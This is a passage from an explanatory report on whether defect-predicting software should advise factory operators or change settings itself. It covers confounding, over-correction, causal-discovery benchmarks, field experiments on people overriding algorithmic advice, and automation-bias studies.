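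The AI group also scored lower on awareness of what was happening in the plant. This is weak evidence that following the advice made people pay less attention to the process, because the two groups answered partly different questions. For example, the AI group answered a question about the software's suggestion, while the other group answered one about which alarm to check first.

The published version of the paper reports better overall performance with AI, but the preprint, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), reports better overall performance without it. The published result fits the other data better, because the researchers graded overall performance by recovery time and the AI group recovered faster.

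### Where participants lost time

Advice doesn't always speed people up, and the observations in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) help explain why. Several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen instructions, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had too little time to follow those instructions fully. Others tried to follow both and became confused when the two seemed to conflict.

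Participants also struggled to tell whether their actions were working. Some thought a correct action had failed and tried another, which was sometimes wrong. The same could happen on the moulding line if an operator raised the barrel temperature and saw no improvement before it had settled. An on-screen countdown to when the temperature should settle might prevent a second, unnecessary change.

People can make mistakes even when entering a command. One participant meant to close a window but pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was the same colour as the "close" button. Software that makes the change after a single confirmation could prevent some of these errors and save the time it takes to enter a new value.

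### How far the results apply to factories

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with 30 to 45 minutes of training on the simulator. Experienced operators might recognise a fault without advice, or spend longer checking advice they distrust. The researchers call for tests with control-room operators.

Everyone also faced the three faults in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results for the hardest one. Researchers questioned participants during the tests, which may have slowed their responses. The faults were plant upsets, with alarms and visible changes in pressure or temperature, whereas an operator who receives a defect forecast may see nothing wrong with the machine.

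No group let the software act alone, which is the largest limitation for choosing between advice and automatic control. The experiments measure how much faster people respond with advice, but not how much longer they take than software. Abbas and colleagues also treated the software's recommended control values as ideal, so the results can't show whether participants would have caught bad advice or accepted it more often when they were in a hurry.

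Abbas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in which 32 graduate students identified the right procedures for abnormal events in a nuclear power plant. Decision support cut decision time and errors by 25%. If it also cut the moulding operator's four minutes of judging and deciding by 25%, it would save one minute, or 14.40 euros after a sudden drift. Halving the time the operator takes to notice the alert would save twice as much.

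### Measuring the delay on a real line

Neither these experiments nor the Port Arthur pilot shows how long factory staff take to act on a defect forecast. The pilot's 12-minute average is how early the warnings came, and the ten minutes in alarm guidance is an allowance rather than a measured response time. The delay matters because the break-even cost of a wrong change is proportional to it when operators accept all good recommendations.

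Many plants may already have some of the data needed to measure response delays. Amazu and colleagues note that process plants log manual interventions but rarely analyse them. A moulding company could record when an alert appears, when the operator opens it, when the setting changes and when the barrel reaches its new temperature. The first interval is the time the operator takes to notice the alert, the second is the time taken to judge it, decide what to do and enter the change, and the third is the machine's delay.

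The company should also count unanswered alerts, since leaving them out would make the operators look faster than they are. It should look at the average delay as well as the median. If an operator answers nine alerts in two minutes each and the tenth in 82 minutes, the median is two minutes but the average is ten. After sudden drifts, the total loss would be the same as if the operator had taken ten minutes to answer each alert. For drifts that get steadily worse, the 82-minute delay would make the loss even greater.

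## Can a model that predicts defects be trusted to change settings?

A defect model learns which readings and settings tend to accompany defects. Choosing a setting also requires an estimate of how changing it would affect the defect rate, and a model that forecasts defects accurately can still get that effect wrong. *Practically Effective Adjustment Variable Selection in Causal Inference* (2025) lists reducing manufacturing defects among the problems that ordinary predictive analysis can't solve, because such analysis doesn't account for which variables cause which.

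### Why hot batches look worse

Suppose operators raise the barrel temperature when the granules are damp, and the heat really does help. They also run a few damp batches cool and a few dry batches hot. These are invented records for 2,000 batches:

| Material | Hot batches | Defective | Cool batches | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp | 900 | 20% | 100 | 40% |
| Dry | 100 | 2% | 900 | 4% |
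| All | 1,000 | 18.2% | 1,000 | 7.6% |

Heat halves the defect rate for both damp and dry granules. Yet hot batches have a higher defect rate overall, because nine out of ten of them used damp granules. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Moisture is a confounder, meaning it affects both the operators' choice of temperature and the defect rate.

A model given only the temperature would predict an 18.2% defect risk for a hot batch and 7.6% for a cool one. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated as long as operators kept choosing temperatures in the same way. But a controller that used the model to choose temperatures would run every batch cool, and 22% of batches would then be defective, up from 12.9% before the controller took over.

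To estimate the effect of heat correctly, engineers can compare hot and cool batches with the same moisture, then weight the results by how common each kind of material is:

risk if every batch is hot = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

risk if every batch is cool = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%

This calculation depends on accurate moisture data. Suppose the operators judge moisture correctly by handling the granules, but the sensor misclassifies one batch in ten. With the sensor's readings, the same calculation gives a risk of 15.4% for hot batches and 13.2% for cool ones, so heat still looks harmful.

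Adding every available reading to the model can also distort its estimate of a setting's effect. If heat prevents defects by thinning the melt, it also lowers the injection pressure, so a model that compares batches at the same pressure would underestimate how much heat prevents defects. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) tests this kind of problem in a simulated factory by setting the batch size to 300. The ordinary models change only the batch size, whereas the causal models also update the variables that depend on it.

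Human review has a clear advantage here because an operator who knows why damp batches run hot would probably refuse to cool one. But an operator who looked only at the shift totals could draw the same wrong conclusion as the controller. Engineers could prevent the mistake at its source by recording why operators change the temperature.

### Rework at an LED factory

The same reversal appeared in production records from the LED maker ams Osram, analysed in *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues, 2024). In one step, a machine sprays phosphor onto a panel of 784 blue LED chips to turn their light white. An operator then checks the panel's average colour and number of invalid measurements and decides whether to rework the panel by adding another layer. Too little phosphor leaves the colour wrong, but nobody can remove any excess.

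The researchers focused on 47,582 panels for which the right choice was not obvious. Reworked panels had a yield (the share of usable chips) 5.8 percentage points lower than the others, but operators had tended to rework the worse panels. After adjusting for colour measurements and shift workload, the researchers estimated that rework had raised the yield of the reworked panels by 4.2 points. Reworking every panel would have raised the average yield by only 0.9 points, because the extra layer spoils some panels.

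The researchers used double machine learning, which combines two models. One predicts the yield from the measurements and the operator's decision, and the other predicts how likely the operator was to choose rework. They are combined so that small errors in either have little effect on the result. The method still assumes that the data include everything important that influenced both the decision and the yield. The researchers tested how strong a missing influence would have to be to overturn their results, and judged one that strong to be highly unlikely.

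Schwarz and colleagues then derived simple rules for when to rework a panel. On held-out records, the rules raised the estimated yield by 1.9 to 3.1 points compared with no rework, not counting the cost of the rework. The operators' decisions had raised it by about 0.7 points. The abstract describes a yield improvement of 2–3%, but the gain over the operators was smaller. The factory had not yet tried the rules in production.

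This method needs similar panels that operators treated differently. If all operators had followed one strict rule, the researchers would have had almost nothing to compare. The inconsistency between operators, which supporters of automatic control see as a weakness, provided the data needed to improve on the operators' decisions. By contrast, Schwarz and colleagues note that manufacturers usually hold recipe settings constant, so production records contain little evidence of what would happen if those settings changed.

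### Deming's funnel

Even with an exact model of what a setting does, software can cause harm by correcting too much. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel onto a target. The marbles scatter around the target even when the funnel stays still. If the experimenter moves the funnel after every drop to offset the last miss, such as 3 cm to the left after a marble lands 3 cm to the right, the scatter gets worse. According to the Deming Institute, he called such changes "tampering".

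Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* includes an even worse rule, which is to place the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. Under this rule, the marbles wander further and further from the target. An operator does much the same by matching the colour of each new batch to the previous batch instead of to the standard.

How much harm tampering does depends on the size of the corrections. Let *e* be the random error of each part, with variance σ², and *u* the offset that past corrections have left in the machine. The part's deviation from target is then u + e. If the controller corrects a fraction *g* of each deviation, the next offset is

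u(next) = u − g·(u + e) = (1 − g)·u − g·e

Once the process has settled, the offset's variance, V, no longer changes, so

V = (1 − g)²·V + g²·σ², which gives V = σ²·g / (2 − g)

Adding the part's own random error gives the total variance:

σ² + σ²·g / (2 − g) = σ² · 2 / (2 − g)

Correcting the full error (g = 1) therefore doubles the variance. If the tolerance limits are three standard deviations from the target and the errors follow a normal distribution, the share of parts outside the limits rises from 0.27% to about 3.4%.

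The formula is the same whether a person or a program makes the correction. In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, the Deming Institute describes volunteers who launched projectiles at a target with a catapult. Results varied most when the volunteers adjusted their aim as they saw fit, and much less when the team fixed the catapult in place and launched it the same way each time. Software that changed the barrel temperature after every false alarm would also be tampering.

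Deming's advice applies to stable processes, but many processes drift. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, argues that active control rarely increases variance in continuous process industries, where it had worked very well for decades. *EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* accepts Deming's claim when errors are independent but shows that feedback can help when the average shifts.

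Suppose the average drifts by a tenth of a standard deviation with each part. Partial correction then leaves the process 0.1/g standard deviations behind the drift. The table gives the average squared deviation from target, including both the scatter and this lag, in units of σ².

| Fraction of each error corrected | Stable process | Drifting process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
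| 10% | 1.05 | 2.05 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.01 |

At this rate of drift, correcting about 30% is close to the best choice. It makes a stable process slightly worse but keeps a drifting one from going badly wrong.

The order of the errors helps engineers tell whether a process is being corrected too little or too much. If parts above target tend to follow other parts above target, the process is probably drifting and needs more correction. If high and low parts tend to alternate, the controller or the operator is probably correcting too much. Adjusting a stable process by the full error after every part produces a correlation of −0.5 between consecutive errors.

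### Settings outside the training data

A model can be accurate for the settings a factory normally uses and badly wrong elsewhere. If the training data contain no barrel temperature above 240 °C, a decision-tree model will predict the same risk at 260 °C as at 240 °C, even if the plastic burns at 260 °C. A linear model will continue the trend from lower temperatures, which may be equally wrong.

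A combination of settings can also be new even when each setting is within its usual range. Combinations that appear in the records may appear too rarely to judge. In the temperature example, only 100 dry batches ran hot, and two were defective. The true defect rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so the records alone barely show whether heat reduces defects in dry batches.

Searching for the best setting makes this problem worse, because the search tends to pick settings whose risk the model underestimates. If 100 combinations of settings had the same risk, and the model's errors were independent with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the combination with the lowest forecast would look about 2.5 points better than it is. This is a reason to distrust predicted improvements such as the 28-point fall in forecast risk that Coutinho and colleagues reported for their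 wood-panel software.

Before the software changes a setting, engineers can check whether few past parts were made with similar settings and materials, and whether models trained on the same data disagree. Either is a warning sign, and the controller should then leave the setting alone or flag the change for a trial.

### New materials and repaired machines

A new supplier or a repair can change what a setting does. *Causal Mechanism Estimation in Multi-Sensor Systems Across Multiple Domains* (2025) points out that factory sensor data shift with the time of day, the machine and the type of part, but most methods for finding causes assume all the data were collected under the same conditions.

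Some of these shifts are easy to notice because readings move outside their usual range, or because parts given a 20% chance of a defect turn out defective 35% of the time. But a model can remain well calibrated after the effect of a setting has reversed. Suppose a new plastic behaves like the old one at 230 °C, the current barrel temperature, but degrades at 235 °C. Shadow running would not expose the error, because the forecasts stay accurate until the software raises the temperature.

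The factory should record the expected effect of each setting change and compare it with the actual effect. If changes that should halve the defect rate no longer do so, engineers need to withdraw the model's write access and test the setting again, even if the defect forecasts still look good.

### Defects that never happen

Successful control removes the data the model learns from. Suppose the software changes settings whenever the model forecasts a defect risk of 20% or more, and this prevents half of the expected defects. Only 10% of the parts with a 20% forecast are then defective. Engineers who didn't account for the software's changes might conclude that the model overestimates the risk and lower those forecasts to 10%. The software would then stop changing settings for these parts, and their defect rate would return to 20%.

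A consistent controller can also make it impossible to separate the effect of a setting from the effect of the condition that triggered it. If software heats every damp batch and no dry ones, the records contain only heated damp batches, at 20%, and unheated dry ones, at 4%, so they no longer show how a damp batch would have turned out without heat.

One sign of this problem is that the model predicts fewer defects each time it is retrained, under conditions that engineers know to be dangerous, even though neither the material nor the machine has improved. Another is that apparent false alarms increase after the software starts changing settings.

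Control engineers have long known that data from a running controller may be enough to retune it but not to learn how the whole process behaves. In *Parameter Estimation with Closed-Loop Operating Data*, Box and MacGregor distinguish between estimating the behavior of the whole process and estimating only the quantities that the controller uses. Action logs and randomly chosen pauses in control can recover some of the missing information.

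### Testing a change

The statistician George Box wrote in 1966 that to find out what happens when you interfere with a system, "you have to interfere with it" (MacTutor, *Quotations*). In a planned experiment, engineers choose the settings to test in advance and assign them to batches at random. If the setting is temperature, the hot and cool batches then contain similar shares of damp material, even if nobody measures moisture.

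For the temperature example, about 350 randomly assigned batches would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between defect rates of 11% and 22%. From the 2,000 ordinary records without moisture readings, the factory would wrongly conclude that running hot increases defects. The experiment would produce about 13 more defective batches than normal production, because half of the batches would run cool. If the factory then ran every batch hot, it would prevent that many defective batches within about 660 batches.

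Engineers can limit the damage from a trial by making smaller changes and holding the parts for inspection. But smaller effects take longer to detect, with half the effect requiring roughly four times as many batches. The trial's result also supports automatic changes only within the range the engineers tested.

Experiments can test several settings together. In a 2 × 2 factorial design, engineers test all four combinations of two values for each of two settings, which shows the effect of each setting and whether that effect depends on the other setting. The Austrian moulding cell's models had a similar advantage over an ordinary defect model, because researchers deliberately varied the settings to produce the training data.

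*Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box* describes industrial teams that began very large experiments and soon abandoned them because the first few runs showed that they should be testing other settings. The teams had planned the whole investigation when they knew least about the process. A short series of small experiments lets engineers use each result to choose the next test.

Idé and Miyaguchi (2025) say in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis* that planned experiments are often impractical for advanced chips, which go through more than a thousand process steps with far too many adjustable settings. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) calls randomised trials infeasible in continuous production, but that is too sweeping. A plant can often alternate between two safe settings at randomly chosen times,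 though a slow process may need days to settle after each switch.

### The Hitachi ABB study

A defect model can help identify the few changes worth testing. The best example is *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022), a study at Hitachi ABB's power-chip factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland.

The factory makes transistor chips in 200 process steps. The researchers had records of 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements for each batch. The company kept the true yields secret by rescaling them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average score was 82.1.

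The team trained a model made of many decision trees on 957 batches and tested it on the other 240. Its forecasts were off by an average of 6.2 points, compared with 9.1 for always predicting the average yield. The improvement is modest and far from enough to identify each bad batch reliably.

The researchers then used SHAP values, which divide each forecast among the model's inputs. They averaged the absolute size of each measurement's contribution across all batches, then added these averages within each process step to rank the steps. Step 25, which implants electrically active atoms in the silicon, ranked first with a score of 4.18, followed by step 166, an etching step, with 2.30. Of the 200 steps, 159 scored less than 0.1.

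A simple correlation analysis would have pointed to the implantation step but not the etching step. Only one of the 3,614 measurements had a correlation with yield stronger than 0.25, and it came from implantation.

Hitachi ABB agreed to test two changes. Nobody could adjust the important measurements directly, but the process engineers suggested that these measurements might depend on which machine did the work. The changes were therefore to send wafers to a particular one of the three implantation machines and a particular one of the four etching machines. For each step, the researchers chose the machine with the best average SHAP value, and the company confirmed that using these machines would not create a bottleneck.

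For the field experiment, the factory divided 24 wafers from one new batch into four equal groups and treated them identically in all other steps:

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Rescaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Poor record | Poor record | 38.2 |
| Recommended | Poor record | 50.6 |
| Poor record | Recommended | 85.7 |
| Recommended | Recommended | 86.0 |

This is strong evidence that the choice of etching machine affected yield. The company's experts also traced the effect to the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine, which scratched the wafers. They linked the implantation problem to particles from two of the machines.

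The evidence about implantation is weaker. The recommended implantation machine added 12.4 points when the etching was bad but only 0.3 when it was good. If the two machines damaged chips independently, better implantation should have saved more chips after good etching than after bad etching. Each group had only six wafers, so chance differences between wafers may explain part of the 12.4 points.

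The experiment also showed that etching mattered far more than implantation, the reverse of the model's ranking. Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used the poor implantation machines more often, so those machines accounted for more of the past variation. A SHAP ranking like this shows where past differences in the forecasts came from, which may not be where the next change would help most.

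### What the reported improvements measure

The study's headline result is a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, the share of chips that fail. This compares the group that used both recommended machines with the historical average, not with the control group. On the rescaled measure, that group scored 86.0 and the historical average was 82.1.

This comparison is much less convincing than the one between groups. It relies on six wafers from one batch, and an ordinary good batch could have produced a similar figure, since about half of the historical batches had already scored above 85.5. But the comparison between groups would exaggerate the benefit, because the control group used the machines with the worst records in both steps.

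Hitachi ABB then applied the method to another transistor chip with unusually low yield. The model pointed to two etching steps that the company's correlation analysis and experts had not identified, and the engineers changed both. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June.

The rollout is encouraging because it took place in normal production, but it had no control group. Maintenance or another change during the summer could have contributed to the improvement. The company also chose this product because its yield was low, and an unusually poor period is often followed by a better one without any intervention.

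Neither result shows how much the engineers contributed, because no group tested the model's choices and the engineers' choices separately. The model ranked the steps, the engineers worked out what the factory could change, and in the first study the model also chose the machines. The engineers' suggestion may have been essential, or an automatic search of machine records may have led to the same test.

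To find out whether a model that predicts defects can be trusted to change settings, a factory could have engineers and software each propose changes from the same list of permitted actions, without showing the engineers the model's ranking, and then test both sets. It would need to repeat this for many problems, since one good suggestion could be luck.

The study also provides little evidence on whether operators should approve routine adjustments. The experts had time to discuss a lasting change of machine, and the factory tested it before adopting it, but an operator with less than a minute to judge a new temperature can't discuss or test it first. Senoner and colleagues warn that their method relies on correlations, and they recommend involving experts and running experiments. The method also can't find a cause that never varies. If an oven always runs at the wrong temperature, the records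 contain no better temperature for comparison.

### Models that estimate causes

Researchers are trying to make production records more useful for choosing actions. Idé and Miyaguchi, who cite the Hitachi ABB study, object that SHAP and other methods based on Shapley values measure each contribution from an arbitrary reference point and make little use of the order of process steps. For each step, their alternative compares the best final result still possible before the step with the best still possible after it. If the lowest achievable number of defects rises from two to five, the method attributes three defects to that step.

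This is a sensible way to trace defects to their source in a long process. But the method learns from the routes that wafers took through the factory in the past, so it could attribute defects to a machine that merely received the worst wafers. The Hitachi ABB experiment guarded against this by sending similar wafers to different machines.

Other methods try to discover causes directly. Ziletti (2026), in *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, compared eight methods on 1,190 simulated batch plants, where the true causes of quality were known. The table shows how often four of the methods ranked a direct cause first. The difficult plants had several problems at once, including a weak signal, strong confounding and causes that affected quality only when they acted together.

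| Method | All plants | Difficult plants | Difficult plants with no cause selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 13% | – |
| Correlation | 64% | 16% | 0% |
| Granger causality: does a variable's past help predict quality? | 79% | 48% | 31% |
| PCMCI+: does the link remain after accounting for other variables? | 78% | 41% | 31% |
| SpaceTime: does adding a cause give a more compact description of the data? | 63% | 41% | 13% |

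Selecting variables by correlation often picked an effect of poor quality instead of a cause, such as a moisture reading taken after the product had formed. A controller could correct such a reading without improving the product. PCMCI+ made this mistake much less often, but sensor errors reduced its share of correct selections from 79% to 47%.

When a method selects no cause, software can leave the settings alone, which is usually safer than acting on a false cause. But a method that ranks a true cause first less than half the time isn't enough on its own to justify automatic changes. Finding causes may be harder or easier in real plants than in the simulated ones. Tight control makes a cause harder to detect by reducing its variation, though adding a controller to an otherwise moderate plant made little difference to how well the better methods performed.

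*CausalTrace* (2025) describes a tool that lets users select a causal link and see how the predicted effect of a change compares with data held out from training. In tests on records from a prototype assembly line for model rockets, two methods applied to the same eight variables found 20 and 15 links. Checking a prediction against held-out data can expose a poor one, but if nobody deliberately changed the setting in that data either, the same confounder can distort both the prediction and the data used to check it.

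*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* addresses questions such as how quality would change if an operator increased a flow rate. Its model learns from simulated data in advance, so engineers don't have to train it separately for each production line. The model outputs the estimated effect, the probability that the change has no effect, and whether the data can identify an effect at all. A controller could use the last two outputs to decide when not to act, but a factory would first need to check them against the results of real trial changes.

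## Do operators keep checking and following the advice?

Decision support relies on operators to keep acting on good recommendations and checking for bad ones. The inspection experiments lasted minutes or hours, but operators on a production line use the same software for months. Over that time they may start to ignore its advice, accept it without thinking or override it out of habit.

### Finding the habits in a log

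Operators tend to ignore advice when it takes more attention than it seems to be worth. On the moulding line, where about three-quarters of the alerts are false alarms, an operator who has checked the dryer 20 times for nothing may stop checking it. Operators follow advice without thinking when it has been right so often that checking seems pointless. When they override advice from habit, they are often continuing a routine from before the software arrived, such as always running the barrel a little hotter than recommended.

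A log that links each recommendation to the operator's response and the inspection results can help engineers tell these habits apart.

| Habit | Signs in the log |
|---|---|
| Ignoring | Operators open fewer alerts each month, and change settings about as often without a recommendation as with one |
| Obeying without thought | Operators accept nearly everything, and take no longer when the readings contradict the recommendation |
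| Overriding from habit | The same operator makes the same change whatever the forecast, and results are no better after overrides |

Engineers can't judge operators by their acceptance rate alone. Suppose 98 of every 100 recommendations are right. An operator who rejects exactly the two wrong ones has an acceptance rate of 98%, but so does one who rejects two at random and almost never catches a mistake. Operators may also be right to accept fewer recommendations if the model has become less accurate. Engineers therefore also need to know how often the recommendations were right in the same period.

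The log also has to include changes operators make when the software recommends nothing. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment with software that recommends when shops should reorder stock, store managers kept postponing recommended orders and rushed to place orders when the software recommended none. A count of rejected recommendations would have missed the rushed orders.

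### Overrides at a car-parts retailer

Little of the field evidence on whether people follow advice comes from machine operators. One of the most informative experiments took place at an American car-parts retailer, where software recommended that stores stop stocking certain products that sold poorly. The merchants who choose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested whether a retailer's merchants had information that the software lacked. The retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

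The overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market but reduced it by 5.77% overall, because most of the products were established or in decline. The software has no sales history to learn from when a part is new, but merchants can ask suppliers how it is selling elsewhere. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants did this all the time.

In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the sales forecast that went into the stocking software, but the software still calculated how much to stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that these changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. Perhaps people should correct a model's inputs and leave its decisions alone, but the two experiments differed in the decisions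 being made as well as in the merchants' role, so they don't isolate the effect of that role.

Even in the successful experiment, the merchants changed far more than they needed to. They overrode the forecasts for about 80% of established products, but this made those forecasts no more accurate on average. The 20% of products with the highest margins accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit. In several lower-margin groups, the merchants' changes reduced profit. If they had reviewed only the top 30% of products, the company would have gained slightly more than it did.

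Kesavan and colleagues also show why a person with useful information can still make a forecast worse. Let *e* be the error in the software's forecast and *h* the change that the merchant makes. The variance of the new error is

var(e + h) = var(e) + var(h) + 2·cov(e, h)

The covariance, cov(e, h), is negative when the merchant's changes tend to offset the software's errors. But every change also adds some randomness of its own, var(h), so reviewing the forecasts reduces the variance only if

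cov(e, h) < −½·var(h)

In the experiment, the variance of the merchants' changes, var(h), was about 2,361, so the changes could reduce the variance of the forecast errors only if their covariance with the software's errors was below −1,181. The covariance was about −2,065, and the variance of the errors fell by about 1,768. If the changes had been just as large but only half as closely related to the software's errors, they would have made the forecasts worse.

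### Vending machines and warehouse boxes

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) describes an experiment in which workers mostly ignored software's advice on what to stock in drinks vending machines around Tokyo. The researcher Kohei Kawaguchi developed the software for the company that runs the machines. Each week it chose the products for each machine, then learned from the sales. It increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers on average didn't follow its advice.

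The workers had a financial incentive to increase sales, so indifference to the results doesn't explain why they ignored the advice. They said the main reason was the extra work. The best performers were more likely than others to ignore the advice. Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the software's starting point. This made workers slightly more willing to follow the recommendations, and HKUST reports that in this case the best performers were more likely to follow them.

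This may have worked because the workers' predictions improved the advice, or because the workers were more willing to accept advice they had helped to shape. The difference matters to a manufacturer because making operators more willing to follow advice does harm when the advice is bad.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tried adapting its warehouse software to its workers. The software specifies which box packers should use and the order in which they should pack the items. According to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Sometimes they knew a better solution, and in other cases they were unwilling or unable to follow a complicated instruction exactly.

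The researchers trained a model to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and the software changed its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, this cut the share of these packages that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut their average packing time by 4.5%.

### What carries over to a production line

The retail results suggest that operators' overrides will be most useful when the model has little relevant history, such as after a change of mould, material or supplier. A factory could have operators approve the software's actions in the first days after such a change and let it act alone within narrow limits the rest of the time. It could also focus review on the few decisions with the most money at stake, as the spare-parts chain might have done.

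The vending-machine result probably applies to moulding too, since an operator running four machines has even less time for extra work. If following a recommendation means walking to another panel and typing in a value, many operators will ignore it, however accurate the model is.

Alibaba's approach is riskier on a production line than in packing. A packer can see whether the items fit in the box, and a box that is too large wastes only a little space. If operators habitually refuse to raise the barrel temperature, software that learned to stop recommending it would be overridden less often, but the line might produce more defects. Before adopting this approach, engineers should find out whether the operators' refusals improve the results.

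None of these experiments tested how well people guard against rare, costly mistakes, such as a bad temperature change that goes unnoticed for hours. By comparison, a merchant who wrongly keeps a slow-selling part in stock loses only some profit on that part.

### Engineers and operators in two process plants

In *Process industry disrupted*, Vegter, Blok and Wesselink (2025) studied how staff at two plants saw such software, as part of a Dutch project on the social acceptance of AI. One, a chemical plant, was still developing a tool to predict production outcomes. The other, a pharmaceutical plant, had recently introduced a tool that helps staff monitor bioreactors, the tanks in which living cells make drug ingredients. The researchers interviewed six employees at each plant, attended meetings and followed operators on video tours.

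The researchers found that engineers treat the plant as a technical system to keep improving, often by automating operators' tasks. Operators have a closer, "symbiotic" relationship with the process. They walk past the equipment, take samples, and interpret the numbers on the screen using what they know about each installation. One engineer said that only four or five of the 30 operators really understood the process. Another thought that operators shouldn't normally change anything.

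At the chemical plant, the tool's developer wanted operators to attend a meeting about the model, but staff did not invite them. The plant manager thought the tool was too immature for operators and that anything irritating had to be removed first. He said that operators who deliberately raise the temperature don't want a notification about it every half hour. Operators could have told the developer which deliberate changes the tool was likely to mistake for faults.

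A senior operator at the pharmaceutical plant said his colleagues had gradually stopped using the tool: "Now I'm the only one to still log in." It had been useful at first. It once alerted him by email to drifting acidity in a tank before the normal monitoring system showed a problem, and he fixed it quickly. But the tool needed a second screen, which he couldn't watch for eight hours, and it wasn't clear what some of its alarms were for.

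The plant's head of data analytics also blamed the models. She said that some raised alarms at the wrong time, and that the models could show that a process needed attention but not why. The plant used to introduce a model and then ask operators what they thought, but it has since begun by asking them which production problems are hard to identify.

This is a believable account of how people come to ignore advice, but it is based on a few interviews. Vegter and colleagues didn't report login records or measure product quality. Four of the six companies they approached refused to take part, so the two plants may not be typical.

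### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The opposite danger, that people rely on software too much, was already partly familiar in the 1980s. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that designers who automate a process to try to remove unreliable operators still leave them the tasks that couldn't be automated, usually watching for failures and taking over when one happens. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice operators get at these tasks.

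Taking over requires skill at controlling the process by hand. An experienced operator moves the process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.

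Operators also need up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

Watching for failures is also hard. Citing earlier research, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operators have no obvious way to check those decisions.

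Much of this applies to advice as well as to automatic control. Bainbridge argues that people who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly than if they had worked out the actions themselves, and get no practice at thinking for themselves. New operators are at a particular disadvantage because they lack the years of manual control that their older colleagues draw on.

The argument is weaker for a moulding line than for a refinery or an aircraft. Bainbridge accepts that a process can shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Shutting down a moulding machine usually is, although someone still has to know how to find the fault.

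### Checking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested several of these ideas in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Students had to find the cause of each fault, order the right repair and control the system by hand until the repair was finished.

In the first experiment, the researchers split 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. The first group had no aid. The second had software that gave a diagnosis. The third group's software also listed actions to take, and the fourth group's also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers warned everyone with an aid that it could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis.

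The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) accepted. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The differences between the three kinds of aid could be due to chance, so limiting software to advice was not enough to keep students from accepting a wrong diagnosis.

Eleven of those 18 students opened every reading needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer than usual on each reading, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down. A factory that logged only whether operators opened the right screens would have classed all 11 as careful.

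Students still made fewer mistakes overall with an aid, roughly 0.4 each over all 19 faults, compared with 1.7 without one. They diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly with an aid and 91% without. But if a wrong diagnosis from the software did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students without an aid would have done better.

In the second experiment, 88 students used the aid that also carried out the repairs. It gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start, and all of them a wrong one at the end. Of the 44 who had seen the early failure, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. The students who had seen the early failure also checked more of the necessary readings (97% compared with 92%), and they were still checking more after 20 correct diagnoses, even though their trust had largely recovered.

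Manzey and colleagues asked the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis what they had seen. Six had not checked everything. Four had opened all the readings but couldn't recall them correctly, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. A warning to "trust your own judgement" would therefore have helped few of them, because most had not formed one.

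### How much skill do people lose?

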